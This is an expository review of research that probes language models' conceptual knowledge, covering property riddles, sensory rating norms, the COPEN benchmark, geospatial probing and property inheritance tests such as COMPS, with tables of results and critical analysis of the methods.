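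The researchers turned people's lists of properties for 266 concepts into fill-in-the-blank prompts, which they gave to language models without extra training. Each new prompt for a concept added another property, up to ten, starting with those that most people had listed. For "bear", the first prompt was "A ___ has fur", and RoBERTa-large ranked "dog", "cat" and "fox" highest. After "is big" and "has claws" were added, it ranked "bear" second, behind "cat". With eight properties, including "is brown" and "lives in woods", it ranked "bear" first.

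Each model's score is its mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 for a concept it ranks first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the score is the average over all concepts. With one clue, RoBERTa-large scored 0.23, about what it would get if it always ranked the right word fourth or fifth. With ten clues, the four models (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa) scored between about 0.5 and 0.85. A model that scores 0.85 must rank the right word first for at least 70 percent of the concepts, since any lower rank gets at most 1/2. Most of the gain came from the first four or five clues, and RoBERTa-large did better with four clues than any other model did with ten.

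Properties that people can see, such as having fur, helped the models less than properties about function ("eats fish") or encyclopedic facts ("is found in forests"). Reporting bias would predict this, but the comparison can't distinguish it from a simpler explanation, that visible properties rule out fewer concepts. The average perceptual property in the lists belongs to about six concepts, and the average non-perceptual one to about three.

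Some errors suggest that the models were adding up associations. "Has rotors" and "has blades" ought to rule out an ordinary plane, but after ten clues about a helicopter, RoBERTa-large still ranked "plane" well ahead of "helicopter". It answered "tiger" correctly after five clues, but five more, including "is a big cat", moved "cat" into first place. In other cases the clues could not settle the answer. The ten properties listed for a buffalo fit a cow equally well, and RoBERTa-large answered "cow".

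In the reverse test, the researchers named the concept and had the models supply the properties. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the properties people listed rank above every other word and close to 0 if they rank far down the list.

| Prompt, after "Everyone knows that" | Some of people's answers | BERT-large, all prompts of this form | RoBERTa-large, all prompts of this form |
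|---|---|---|---|
| a ladder is made of ___ | metal, wood | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| a bucket is a ___ | container, vessel | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| a bear has ___ | fur, claws, teeth | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| an anchor has a ___ | chain, cable | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| a hamster is ___ | small, alive | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The models did best on materials and categories, and worst on the adjectives that follow "is". The two BERT models predicted that nearly everything was made of wood. The models' ranking of the correct answers correlated only weakly with how many people had given each one, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.39 for RoBERTa-large.

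The two directions use different scores, and the reverse test gives one clue where the riddles give up to ten, so the results do not show that the models could recognize a bear but not describe one. The reverse test also marks many true answers as errors. RoBERTa-large completed "a bear has ___" with "teeth" and "claws", then with "eyes" and "ears", which bears also have but which people had not listed. For "anchor", it proposed "job" and "personality", which apparently refer to a television anchor.

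### Why commonsense items are hard to write

One difficulty for test designers is that they can't collect this knowledge from text, because no sentence states it. Gordon and Van Durme give the example that people can't walk through walls, which children learn before they can read. Designers have to ask people instead, as Weir and colleagues' source did. But people who list properties also leave out obvious ones, such as that a dog is larger than a pencil.

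Texts may leave even more unsaid about general categories. He, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, argue that people talk about instances, such as flu, much more than about broader concepts, such as contagious disease. They tried COMET, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce causes and effects of everyday events. Its training data included the fact that people catch colds from being near someone sick. COMET did not give this cause for a cold, for chickenpox or for "a contagious disease", and the cause it gave for chickenpox involved chickens. These are a few examples from an online demonstration, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

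Most commonsense questions also have many right answers. For example, accepting an invitation and declining it are both ordinary. Designers often avoid this problem by offering two options. In one such test, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose between "she lost her appetite" and "she poured milk in the bowl". But with only two options, guessing scores well. In Shwartz and Choi's experiment, the largest GPT-2 scored 61 percent, while always choosing the more common answer scored 55.

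People may disagree about the answer, but lists of properties are a poor measure of how much they disagree. In Weir and colleagues' data, 27 people wrote that a bear has fur and 7 that it has paws, but the other 20 surely didn't think bears lack paws. Some apparent disagreement is only misreading. One of Paik and colleagues' workers rated stop signs equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

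Ratings are better evidence because everyone answers the same question. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared the average ratings that separate groups of people gave the same words. The correlation was 0.93 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, but only 0.62 for how exciting or calming it is. So even averages over many people can differ noticeably, and individuals will differ more. These are ratings of single words, and people could agree more or less about whether a commonsense statement is true.

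A statement about a category, such as "Birds can fly", can be true despite exceptions such as penguins. If a designer marks that sentence as true, a model that answers "false" may lack knowledge about birds or may be interpreting the sentence as a claim about all birds. Adding "most", as Liu and colleagues did for colors, resolves the ambiguity here but doesn't work for every tacit assumption. Prince's list of such assumptions about countries includes having a queen, which most countries do not.

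Finally, the wording of a test item supplies part of the answer. To ask whether people have spleens, a designer has to put "people" and "spleen" in one sentence, which alone suggests a connection. Even the choice of "a" or "an" can give the answer away. Models tended to complete "A ___ buzzes" with "bee" but "An ___ buzzes" with "insect", so Weir and colleagues dropped every concept that begins with a vowel sound. They also began their prompts with "Everyone knows that" to steer the models towards general truths. Without those three words, RoBERTa-large's score on prompts such as "a bear has ___" fell by nearly 0.3 from 0.32.

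### Rating words by sense and movement

Xu and colleagues avoided several of these problems by asking for ratings, which don't require a list of acceptable words and which the researchers could compare with ratings from many people. The ratings also covered knowledge that people might need a body to acquire, such as how much smell matters to the idea of a flower.

The human ratings came from two large collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities that don't refer to a particular sense or movement. Xu and colleagues used seven:

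- how good or bad the meaning is
- how much control the word makes the reader feel
- how exciting or calming it is
- the size of what it refers to
- its association with men or women
- how concrete it is
- how easy it is to imagine

In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a concept through each of six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions performed with each of five body parts (foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, head, and torso). About 4,442 words appear in both collections.

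The researchers put the same questions, with one change, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. When they asked the model how much it experienced a word through the senses, the reply was that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings do instead. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict people's ratings, not that it has the experiences behind them.

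To decide what counted as good agreement, the researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
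|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 passed in four sensory categories (sight, touch, taste and sensations inside the body) and two motor categories (hand/arm and head). The human comparison used only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each body part, compared with 22,730 for each non-sensory quality. Small samples make differences harder to detect, so it is easier for a model to pass. This makes the many failures on senses and movement more convincing. The gap also remained after the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were.

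In the OpenAI models, agreement was lowest for movement. But when Xu and colleagues compared the distances between words, the Google models did about equally badly on senses and movement. The drop from senses to movement is therefore less well established than the drop from non-sensory qualities to either.

Training on images seems to have helped, though unevenly. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for some correlations with people's average ratings that the published article shows only in charts.

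| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Exciting or calming | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways besides its training on images, so a higher score alone would be weak evidence that the images helped. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 improved more on dimensions closely tied to sight. They used the human ratings to calculate each dimension's correlation with sight, which was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 did improve more on the dimensions with stronger correlations, and the strength of the correlation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions. It accounted for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM 2. When the researchers replaced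 sight with other dimensions in the earlier version, the pattern was weaker for dimensions less related to seeing.

Paik and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale, when models trained on captioned pictures recovered object colors with less reporting bias, though still with some. But Xu and colleagues briefly mention that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model that handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. If that holds up, more text or better training may be another way, besides images, to close part of the gap.

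The study supports a fairly strong claim about what text can teach. When GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, judged how good or bad thousands of words are, its judgments almost exactly matched people's average judgments. But people had also rated and corrected its answers during training, which could have passed on some knowledge that isn't in ordinary text. Xu and colleagues think this effect was small, though they couldn't check because the companies don't publish the details.

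The study doesn't establish why senses and movement were harder. People may write less about what their legs and torsos do, in which case the gap is another example of reporting bias and more text could narrow it. Or the knowledge may depend on having moved and touched things. Xu and colleagues offer both explanations for the motor results, and the ratings can't show which is right. In some studies, people born blind understand color words much as sighted people do, which suggests that language can carry more sensory knowledge than one might expect. But unlike the models, which had no senses, blind people can also draw on their other senses.

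Success on one kind of sensory question doesn't guarantee success on another. The largest PaLM named the typical color of four in five single-color objects, yet its successor, PaLM 2, matched people's level of agreement on none of the six senses. A typical color is a single word that some text probably contains, whereas people rarely write down how strongly they experience "justice" through hearing on a scale from 0 to 5. To find out whether text alone could supply such knowledge, researchers would need models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. Xu and colleagues recommend smaller, open models for this kind of work.

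## COPEN: a benchmark for concepts

LAMA includes some questions about categories, and the commonsense tests cover properties such as color, but neither tests whether a model's answers are consistent across the levels of a hierarchy. In 2022, Peng and colleagues released COPEN, a benchmark for conceptual knowledge. Its three tasks test whether a model can identify entities of the same kind, judge what is true of a category, and choose the level of a concept chain that fits an entity in a given sentence. They concluded that language models "systematically lack conceptual knowledge".

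All three tasks use one taxonomy of 446 concepts. The researchers started from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, and kept the concepts with at least five instances. They matched each one by hand to its equivalent in Wikidata, then used Wikidata's "subclass of" links to add concepts and its "instance of" links to attach 45 million entities. Finally, they simplified the taxonomy. For example, DBpedia places "person" under "animal", "eukaryote" and "species", while COPEN makes it a top-level concept, so COPEN can't test whether models apply the properties of animals to people.

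The training items come from eleven of the taxonomy's 23 top-level concepts, including person, organization and language. The test items come from the other twelve, including species, food, place and disease. A model might therefore learn a task from writers and football clubs and then be tested on birds and diseases.

| Task | Example | Right answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Which of 21 entities is most similar to Inter Milan? | Pohang Steelers | 9,487 |
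| Property | "Mammals raise their young on milk" | true | 8,855 |
| Context | "Dolly is running on the grassland": horse, mammal or animal? | animal | 5,978 |

Fine-tuned BERT scored lower when the training and test sets shared no concepts. When the researchers divided the items at random instead, its score rose from 27.3 to 63.4 percent on similarity, from 68.1 to 75.4 on properties and from 49.5 to 65.4 on context. They conclude that models can easily learn conceptual knowledge from training items, which would make a test with shared concepts misleading. Some of the gain may also come from remembering particular entities, since a random split can put the same football club in both sets.

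The next table covers the base versions of six models. GPT-Neo is an open GPT-style model, while BART and T5 take one text as input and produce another. Each cell gives the percentage correct with zero-shot probing, a linear probe and fine-tuning, in that order. "Chains" is the harder version of the property task, where a model must be right at every level of a chain.

| | Similarity | Property | Chains | Context |
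|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.8 | 50.0 | 7.2 | 27.7 |
| BERT | 20.3 / 16.1 / 27.3 | 49.4 / 61.6 / 68.1 | 22.5 / 24.2 / 23.2 | 37.6 / 34.3 / 49.5 |
| RoBERTa | 15.5 / 12.0 / 22.3 | 49.2 / 61.9 / 72.0 | 21.6 / 13.1 / 18.3 | 31.4 / 30.0 / 52.6 |
| GPT-2 | 7.9 / 4.3 / 20.1 | 51.5 / 64.8 / 70.4 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 32.3 / 34.5 / 54.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 7.9 / 11.0 / 18.3 | 52.2 / 62.2 / 68.2 | 22.5 / 15.0 / 19.0 | 32.6 / 39.6 / 47.4 |
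| BART | 14.4 / 8.4 / 21.0 | 48.7 / 58.5 / 68.2 | 20.6 / 10.5 / 16.7 | 33.6 / 43.7 / 51.3 |
| T5 | 15.2 / 4.9 / 27.9 | 55.9 / 66.9 / 72.5 | 22.5 / 18.0 / 18.0 | 42.3 / 24.7 / 53.2 |
| People | 79.5 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 85.6 |

People did far better than every model on every task. The human score on the similarity task comes from annotators who answered 1,000 of the test items after a little practice. On the property and context tasks, the human score is how often one annotator agreed with the majority of three others.

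### Entities of the same kind

Inter Milan is a football club, so the right answer in the example is the Pohang Steelers, a South Korean club, even though texts mention Inter Milan more often together with Milan. The researchers chose 174 concepts, none of which contains another, and for each one took the 50 entities that appear most often in Wikipedia. Each item has a query, one entity of the same kind and 20 distractors. Five of the distractors are of a related kind, such as birds when the query is a mammal.

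The researchers then made the items harder for any model that relies on association. They used GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, to measure association. For each query, they sampled five possible answers and kept the one least associated with the query. When they sampled distractors, they kept every one that was more associated with the query than the answer was, but only a fifth of the rest. They also dropped items in which the query and the answer share a word, such as Stanford University and the University of California.

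A program that always picked the entity with the closest GloVe vector would therefore get almost everything wrong. Random guessing scores 4.8 percent and choosing by association scores even less, so BERT's 20.3 percent is more impressive than it looks. That score is also a poor estimate of how often BERT groups things correctly in general. On 688 of the discarded items with a shared word, BERT scored 68.9 percent with no training. The researchers attribute this to the shared word, probably correctly, but BERT's score on ordinary pairs of entities presumably lies between the two figures.

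People also answered filtered items and got 79.5 percent right, so the filtering doesn't explain the gap between models and people. People were evidently much better than the models at ignoring association when the question was about kinds.

The models tended to rank distractors of a related kind above the others. Peng and colleagues calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the distractors, which is higher when a model ranks them nearer the top. BERT's figures were 25.1 percent for distractors of a related kind and 15.7 percent for the others. Ordering the 20 distractors at random would have given about 18 percent for both. GPT-2 showed the same pattern more weakly, with 21.1 and 17.0 percent. The researchers conclude that models separate broad kinds, such as animals and countries, better than narrow ones, such as mammals and birds.

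This is some evidence that members of a category group together in these models, but a model could also produce the same ranking from association alone, because texts about mammals mention birds more often than they mention countries. Models may even get their hierarchies from co-occurrence.

On this task, the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 24.8 percent with no training and 43.7 percent after fine-tuning, but only 4.7 percent with a linear probe, which is chance. The probe read the model's output at a single position, so it may have missed information elsewhere in the model. A low linear-probe score on COPEN is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

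### Properties along a chain

The property items come from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from ordinary texts. The researchers found statements about the concepts in their taxonomy and made false ones by swapping in another concept's name. Annotators then checked the results, because a swap can produce a true statement by accident.

With no training, the six models scored between 48.7 and 55.9 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on categories that were not in the test, they scored between 68.1 and 72.5 percent, well above chance but well short of 91.4. The models therefore probably drew at least partly on what they had already learned about the test categories.

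Most of the remaining errors were false positives, in which the model accepted a false statement. They made up 78.0 percent of fine-tuned BERT's errors and 72.5 percent of RoBERTa's, but only 52.5 percent of GPT-Neo's. Peng and colleagues suspected that models accept a false statement when its words often appear together. For example, a Wikipedia article about a Chinese temple mentions both the World Monuments Fund and painted decoration, which might lead a model to accept "Monuments are used for decoration".

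To test this, the researchers searched Wikipedia for the article that best matched each false statement, using a standard search-engine score of word overlap. BERT wrongly accepted statements with higher scores more often, and the other five models showed the same trend. This fits the evidence from LAMA that models rely on association. But the score adds up the matches for each word, so it also tends to be higher for longer statements. A false statement whose words all fit one article may also simply be more plausible. The researchers did not alter any training text, so they did not show that the overlap caused the errors.

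The chain scores matter more for the question of hierarchy. Peng and colleagues tested models on 102 chains, each with one property. On the chain from horse to mammal to animal, "raise their young on milk" is true of horses and mammals but false of animals, and a model has to get all three right. Models scored fairly high on single statements but low on chains. The researchers conclude that models can recall properties of individual concepts but hardly understand how the concepts are related.

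A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the contrast by itself is weaker evidence than it seems. If guessing gets 50 percent of single judgments right and 7.2 percent of chains, the number of judgments in a typical chain, n, follows from

0.5ⁿ = 0.072, so n ≈ 3.8

If a model gets a fraction p of single judgments right and its errors at different levels are independent, it should get a fraction p^3.8 of the chains right.

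| After fine-tuning | Single judgments (%) | Chains predicted from independent errors (%) | Chains reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.1 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.0 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 | 70.4 | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 68.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| BART | 68.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 |
| T5 | 72.5 | 29.5 | 18.0 |
| People | 91.4 | 71.1 | 91.2 |

BERT's drop from 68 to 23 percent is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so it doesn't show that chains are harder for BERT than the single statements in them. But we would also expect independent errors from a model that stores each statement separately. If BERT used the fact that horses are mammals, a correct judgment about mammals should make a correct judgment about horses more likely, and BERT would get more chains right than it would with independent errors.

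The other five models did worse than predicted. They may have tended to repeat an answer along a chain where the right answer changes, for instance by accepting that horses, mammals and animals all feed their young on milk. Their tendency to accept false statements fits this explanation. But with only 102 chains, each chain changes a model's score by about a percentage point, and only the gaps for RoBERTa and T5 are clearly larger than chance variation.

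People did much better than predicted, which suggests that their answers at different levels support one another. However, the chains vary in length, which makes all the predictions slightly too high. A more serious problem is that the 91.4 percent accuracy for people comes from the 2,159 test statements that had four annotators. Those statements were all initially labeled false, and the ones in the chains may be easier. If people judged the chain statements correctly 97.6 percent of the time, they would get 91.2 percent of chains entirely right even if their errors were independent.

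On the zero-shot chains, BERT, GPT-Neo and T5 all scored 22.5 percent, or 23 chains out of 102, although they are very different models, possibly because they gave the same answer to every statement. A model that always answers "true" gets a chain right whenever the property holds at every level, and there may be 23 such chains.

Another coincidence supports this explanation. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the property task, and when they scored only the word "true" or "false", all three models got exactly 47.2 percent of the single statements right, as they would if they always gave the same answer. But the models' published scores on single statements differ and come from another scoring method, so the explanation works only if the chain scores were also based on the answer word alone. It remains a conjecture that researchers can't easily check, because they have to submit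 predictions to an online service to get test scores, according to the code repository of Peng and colleagues.

If the conjecture is right, the score to beat on chains is 22.5 percent rather than 7.2, and no model in the table clearly beats it, with or without fine-tuning. That would strengthen the case that these models did not connect properties across levels. It would also explain why four of the six did worse on chains after fine-tuning, since a model that stops giving the same answer every time can get chains wrong that it had been getting right by default.

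### The right level for a sentence

In the context task, the model reads a sentence about an entity and chooses among the concepts on that entity's chain. For "Dolly is running on the grassland", the options are horse, mammal and animal. The expected answer is "animal", because the sentence doesn't show that Dolly is a horse or any other mammal. Some entities belong to several chains. In "He was nominated by President Jimmy Carter to the court", Carter could be a businessperson, a writer or a politician, and the model should choose "politician".

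To see how much the sentence mattered, the researchers also tested the models without it. Between 59.2 percent (T5) and 76.7 percent (GPT-2) of the zero-shot errors matched the answer the model gave without the sentence. Most items have only three or four options, so some of these matches are coincidence, but random errors would match less than half the time. The models seem to default to one category for each entity.

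The researchers also divided the errors on entities with several chains into two types. Of BERT's errors, 29.0 percent were on the wrong chain, such as "businessperson" for Carter, and 71.0 percent were at the wrong level of the right chain. For the other models, 68.0 to 88.5 percent were at the wrong level. Peng and colleagues infer that hierarchy is harder for models than telling senses apart. To support this, they would need to show how often a random wrong answer would be at the wrong level, which depends on how many options of each type an item offers.

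The bigger difficulty is that most of the wrong answers are true. All the options come from the entity's own chains, so a model that answers "horse" has the right category for Dolly, but the answer is more specific than the sentence supports. Avoiding that mistake takes a different skill from knowing that horses are mammals, so a model can fail this task completely even if it has a perfect taxonomy.

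The rule is also not obvious from the question. The instruction for T5 was to "select a contextually related concept", and "horse" is arguably related to running on grassland. People learned the rule through training and practice. Fine-tuning gives models a similar chance to learn it, and it raised the scores of all six models by 11 to 22 points. Part of this gain probably comes from learning the rule.

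These objections explain only part of the models' poor results. Small models did much worse than people on all three tasks, including the two where the question is clear. But "systematically lack" is too strong for models that told broad kinds apart, judged about 70 percent of properties correctly in categories they weren't trained on, and mostly gave true answers when they failed the context task. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the models' knowledge of categories was patchy, easily swayed by association, and poorly connected from one level to the next.

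### Larger and later models

Peng and colleagues also tested bigger versions of three of the models. The gains were clearest for T5 after fine-tuning. For the two largest versions, they used a method that needs less computing power and adjusts only a small share of the parameters.

| Fine-tuned T5 | Similarity (%) | Property (%) | Context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11.5 | 71.9 | 44.3 |
| Base | 27.9 | 72.5 | 53.2 |
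| Large | 32.3 | 73.7 | 55.5 |
| 3 billion parameters | 41.2 | 76.4 | 57.5 |
| 11 billion parameters | 43.7 | 78.6 | 57.3 |

The researchers call the improvements from size generally marginal. This fits the property scores, and the context scores beyond the base version, but the largest T5 scored nearly four times as high as the smallest on similarity. Without training on the tasks, size helped less. From the smallest T5 to the largest, the similarity score rose from 11.6 to 24.8 percent and the context score from 40.1 to 41.3 percent, while property scores stayed near chance at every size. So it isn't clear whether the bigger models knew more about categories or were just better at learning the tasks, a question the researchers also raise.

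The original COPEN study could not test the largest models of the time, such as GPT-3. Yu, Wang and colleagues did so a year later in *KoLA* (2023), a set of 19 tests of world knowledge that includes 100 items from each COPEN task. Its first two rounds covered 28 models, and prompts could include up to five solved examples. The main results are standardized scores, which compare each model with the other 27 rather than giving the percentage of items it got right. GPT-4 scored 69.5 on similarity, 48.6 on properties and 51.4 on context, but its lower score on properties doesn't mean that it got fewer of those items right.

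Within a task, each additional correct answer raises the standardized score by the same amount, so differences in score can be converted to numbers of items. On similarity, every model's score differs from the lowest by a whole multiple of about 1.06, which should correspond to one item. By this calculation, GPT-4 got 45 more similarity items right than the lowest-scoring models.

| Items right out of 100, above the lowest-scoring models | Similarity | Property | Context |
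|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 39 | 75 | 55 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 35 | 73 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 77 | 59 |

These figures are reconstructions, not published results. They match the models' actual percentages only if the lowest-scoring models got nothing right, which is likely. Thirteen models tied for the lowest property score. GPT-3.5 got 79 more of the 100 items right than they did, so they got at most 21 right, while guessing would get 50. Presumably they failed to answer in the required form, as most of them had not been trained to follow instructions.

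If the reconstruction is right, GPT-4 did about as well as the largest fine-tuned T5 and clearly worse than people. With 100 items per task, each figure could easily be off by eight to ten points, so the differences among the four models on properties and context mean little.

FLAN-T5 is the most informative case because it is a T5 model trained further to follow instructions. With a few examples in the prompt, it came within five points of the fine-tuned T5 of the same size on all three tasks. Without fine-tuning or examples, that T5 had scored near chance on properties. T5 therefore probably had much of the knowledge that COPEN's zero-shot probes failed to find, and eliciting it required a better way of prompting the model.

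Scores on the context task also seem to depend on whether the model is shown solved examples. *NeuroComparatives* (Howard, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 got 40.9 percent right without any, compared with about 57 percent in KoLA. The model versions and test items differ, but the gap is what one would expect if solved examples teach a model to choose only what the sentence supports.

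Howard and colleagues mainly built a collection of machine-written comparisons, such as that food processors are often more expensive than blenders. Adding comparisons among the candidate concepts to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score slightly, to 42.8 percent. They also raised the largest GPT-2's similarity score from 11.7 to 13.3 percent with a new wording, which started a sentence with "Compared to" and the two entities. They then chose the candidate that made the sentence sound most natural.

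A brief search found no COPEN scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The available results are for models that are now several generations old, so it is unknown whether current models still do worse than people.

*Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) argues that benchmarks made of isolated questions are a poor measure of whether a model can tell closely related concepts apart. It instead has models play a game with one another in which they must describe and distinguish concepts. The models' win rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their scores on a question-answering benchmark. The paper presents this as evidence that the game measures conceptual knowledge, but it also means the game ranked the models much as ordinary questions did.

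### A similar test for places

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) kept closer to COPEN's design in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*. They generated questions from a knowledge graph and tested eight open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, through both their answers and their activations. The concepts are direction (north, south, east, west), distance (close, far) and topology (within, bordering), and the entities are 506 wards (local electoral districts) in English cities.

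Their main addition is to pair each question with its opposite. If a model answers "yes" to "Is Prescot west of Todmorden?", it should answer "no" to "Is Prescot east of Todmorden?" Accuracy counts each question separately, while consistency counts a pair only if both answers are right. The table gives results for yes/no questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Consistency with reasoning (%) |
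|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55 | 26 | 62 | 40 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 52 | 18 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48 | 11 | 62 | 41 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 49 | 0.3 | 56 | 31 |

Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 model got about half the questions right but almost never both questions of a pair. A model that gives nearly every question the same answer would score this way. Paired questions reveal this pattern better than COPEN's chains do, because a constant answer gets some chains right.

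Radouane and colleagues describe explicit reasoning as largely ineffective and leave it out of their later tests. But in their own results on yes/no questions, reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the eight models and consistency for all eight. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered accuracy for seven of the eight, most sharply for Llama, from 72 to 51 percent. Leaving reasoning out makes the later tests less relevant to current models, many of which reason before they answer.

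The distance questions have a weakness like that of COPEN's context task, because the right answer depends on a rule that the model isn't given. The researchers counted two wards as close if they were at most 47.76 kilometers apart, a figure based on the typical distance between wards. Few people would call two city wards 45 kilometers apart "close". The answers imply stricter limits, below 32 kilometers for seven of the eight models. When the researchers scored Llama by its own limit, 16.8 kilometers, its accuracy rose from 62.4 to 70.0 percent. They estimated this limit from the same answers, so some improvement is unsurprising.

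Next the researchers trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations which concept, or combination of concepts, a question was about. For the Llama and Qwen3 models, the probes were almost always right, but this task is easy because the question contains a word such as "north" or "far". In a harder test, they trained the probes on "north", "south", "close" and "within" and tested them on "east", "west", "far" and "borders". The probes still got 80 to 83 percent right, so these models represent "east" in some of the same ways as "north". This is evidence that the models group these words by concept, but "east" and "north" also appear in similar sentences, and the researchers ran no control task to show what the probes could have learned on their own.

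For the three Mistral models, the probes got only 53 to 58 percent right even on the easy version. Radouane and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at forming abstract concepts. But spotting the word "north" would be enough to do better, so a technical problem with the probes seems at least as likely.

In the last test, the researchers gave the models the coordinates of each ward, the distance and compass bearing between them, and the rule for what counts as close, so the models no longer needed to know any geography. Most still got only about half the yes/no questions right, and the best average improvement was 1.9 points. Radouane and colleagues conclude that the models don't connect words such as "close" with numbers. But the researchers ran this test without reasoning, so the models may instead have had trouble comparing two numbers in a single step.

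## Property inheritance: from birds to robins

Someone who learns that birds have hollow bones will probably conclude that robins have them too. Psychologists have disagreed since the late 1960s about how people make this inference, and the two main explanations predict different answers from a language model.

In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that memory contains something like a taxonomy. "Airedale" has an "is a" link to "dog", "dog" has one to "mammal", and each property is stored at the highest level where it holds, so "breathes" is stored at "animal". People then don't have to learn separately that each breed of terrier breathes. But to confirm that Airedales breathe, they have to follow the links up to "animal", so statements that span more links should take longer to confirm. Collins and Quillian found this delay, but later studies often did not.

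In the rival explanation, people compare the features they know of Airedales with those they know of animals in general, without using the links. Sloman (1998) tested this idea on inheritance in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*. In one of his examples, all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, and the question is whether all stereos do. People often failed to draw the conclusion even though they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment, and their judgments tended to follow how similar the two categories were. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) summarizes his results as showing that people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins.

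People can follow the links if they have to. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, taught students hierarchies of invented categories and timed their answers. In three experiments, where the students saw examples or a diagram, they took no longer to answer when the categories were further apart in the hierarchy. In the fourth, they only memorized sentences such as "All HOBNIKs are FACNERs". They then took 3.3 seconds on average to confirm a memorized sentence, 5.3 seconds for a conclusion that spanned two links and 6.9 seconds for one that spanned three. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people fall back on following links, which is slow, when they know little else about the categories.

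People also don't rely on appearance alone. When Gelman and Markman tested four-year-olds on cases where category membership and appearance conflicted, the children went by category about two-thirds of the time.

The two explanations predict that different categories will receive a new property, so a language model's answers can show which explanation is correct. Response times can't show this because the model passes every word through the same number of layers.

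| Question | Stored taxonomy | Computed similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Birds have it. Do robins? | yes | very likely |
| Birds have it. Do penguins? | yes, as surely as robins | less likely than robins |
| Birds have it. Do bats? | it doesn't follow | more likely than chairs |
| Robins have it. Do birds? | it doesn't follow | about as likely as from birds to robins |

### Wugs and daxes

A model could pass COPEN's concept chains by recalling a separate sentence for each level. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, wanted a test that recall could not pass. COMPS consists of minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one respect, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". The model gets a pair right if

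log p(can fly | A robin) > log p(can fly | A penguin)

Guessing would get half the pairs right. The format avoids two weaknesses of LAMA, since a property can be several words long and it doesn't matter how many other things robins can do.

The properties come from the same lists that Weir and colleagues used, with the gaps filled by hand. For example, people had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. The completed lists cover 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

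For each property, the researchers chose wrong concepts in four ways. If the property was having stripes and the right answer was a zebra, the wrong answer could be a horse (its neighbor in WordNet), a deer (which shares many of its properties), a giraffe (whose name has a similar co-occurrence vector) or a bat (chosen at random). They tested 22 models on the resulting 49,280 pairs. The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.

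Even the worst model chose correctly 71 percent of the time when the wrong concept was random, but the best reached only 76 percent when it was similar to the right one. For individual models, accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the wrong concept was similar. The models were much less reliable at choosing whether a walrus or a shark is a mammal than at choosing whether a bear or a bottle breathes. GPT-J chose correctly against all four wrong concepts 53 percent of the time, far above the 6.25 percent expected from guessing.

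Misra and colleagues then introduced invented words. The table gives average accuracy over the 22 models for pairs about animals.

| Version | Sentences the model compares | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known animal | A robin / penguin can fly. | 67.1 |
| Invented word | A wug is a robin / penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9 |
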